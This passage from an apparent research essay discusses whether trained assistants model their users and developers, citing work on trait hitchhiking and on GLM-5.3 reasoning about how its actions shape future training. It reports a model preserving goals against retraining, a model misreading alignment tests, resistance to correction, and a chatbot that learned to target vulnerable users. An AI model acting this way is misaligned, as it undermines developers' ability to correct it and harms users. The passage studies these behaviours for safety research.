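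A user model could also spread without being necessary. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level $\bar z$ when each variant spreads in proportion to its success $w$:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

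For example, suppose half of an assistant's answers involve thinking about the user, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is 0.05, and dividing it by the average success rate of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of answers that involve thinking about the user rises from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same result whether thinking about the user improved the answers or merely accompanied something else that did. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with good actions and less common when the correlation was negative. Finding a user model in a trained assistant would therefore not prove that the assistant needed one.

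### Predicting what developers want

Models sometimes reason about their developers as well. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, read transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3 and found that it occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. The test environments did not mention training.

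GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, and warn that a model could use it to preserve bad goals. Their evidence consists of transcript examples, which show that such reasoning occurs but not what caused it.

Even a model that meant to serve its developers could be wrong about what they want. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but conclude that the test rewards always following instructions, when the developers wanted it to refuse dangerous ones. A correct idea can also go out of date if the developers change their minds, and a model protecting their earlier wishes might work against the new training. Its model of its developers would then make it less corrigible, much like Arbital's imagined AI that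 works out its programmers' corrections and then ignores the programmers.

### Separating the principal from the grader

The experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Højmark and colleagues don't test whether training teaches a model to foresee changes in a person's goals. Williams and colleagues fixed each user's vulnerability from the start, and Højmark and colleagues used sets of documents that each gave the grader and the other authorities fixed preferences. The observations of GLM-5.3 involve no controlled comparison.

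Such a comparison could train two copies of a flat-hunting assistant on simulated users whose wishes change after events in their lives. For the first copy, users with a sick parent would usually come to want a spare room, and users with a new job would usually want a shorter commute. For the second, the researchers would shuffle these changes among users, so that wishes changed just as often but unpredictably. Both copies would earn reward only if the user wanted the flat at the end. If only the first copy began to act on changes before users mentioned them, its training would have selected for a predictive model of goal change.

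The researchers would still have to find out whether the assistant was predicting the user's wishes or the grader's, because in this training the grader rewards exactly what the user wants. They could convince the assistant that the grader now preferred large flats, without changing what the users wanted, and see which flats it chose. Developers could try to avoid conflicts between the grader and the user by letting real users do the grading, but the chatbot that learned to pick out vulnerable users was graded that way.
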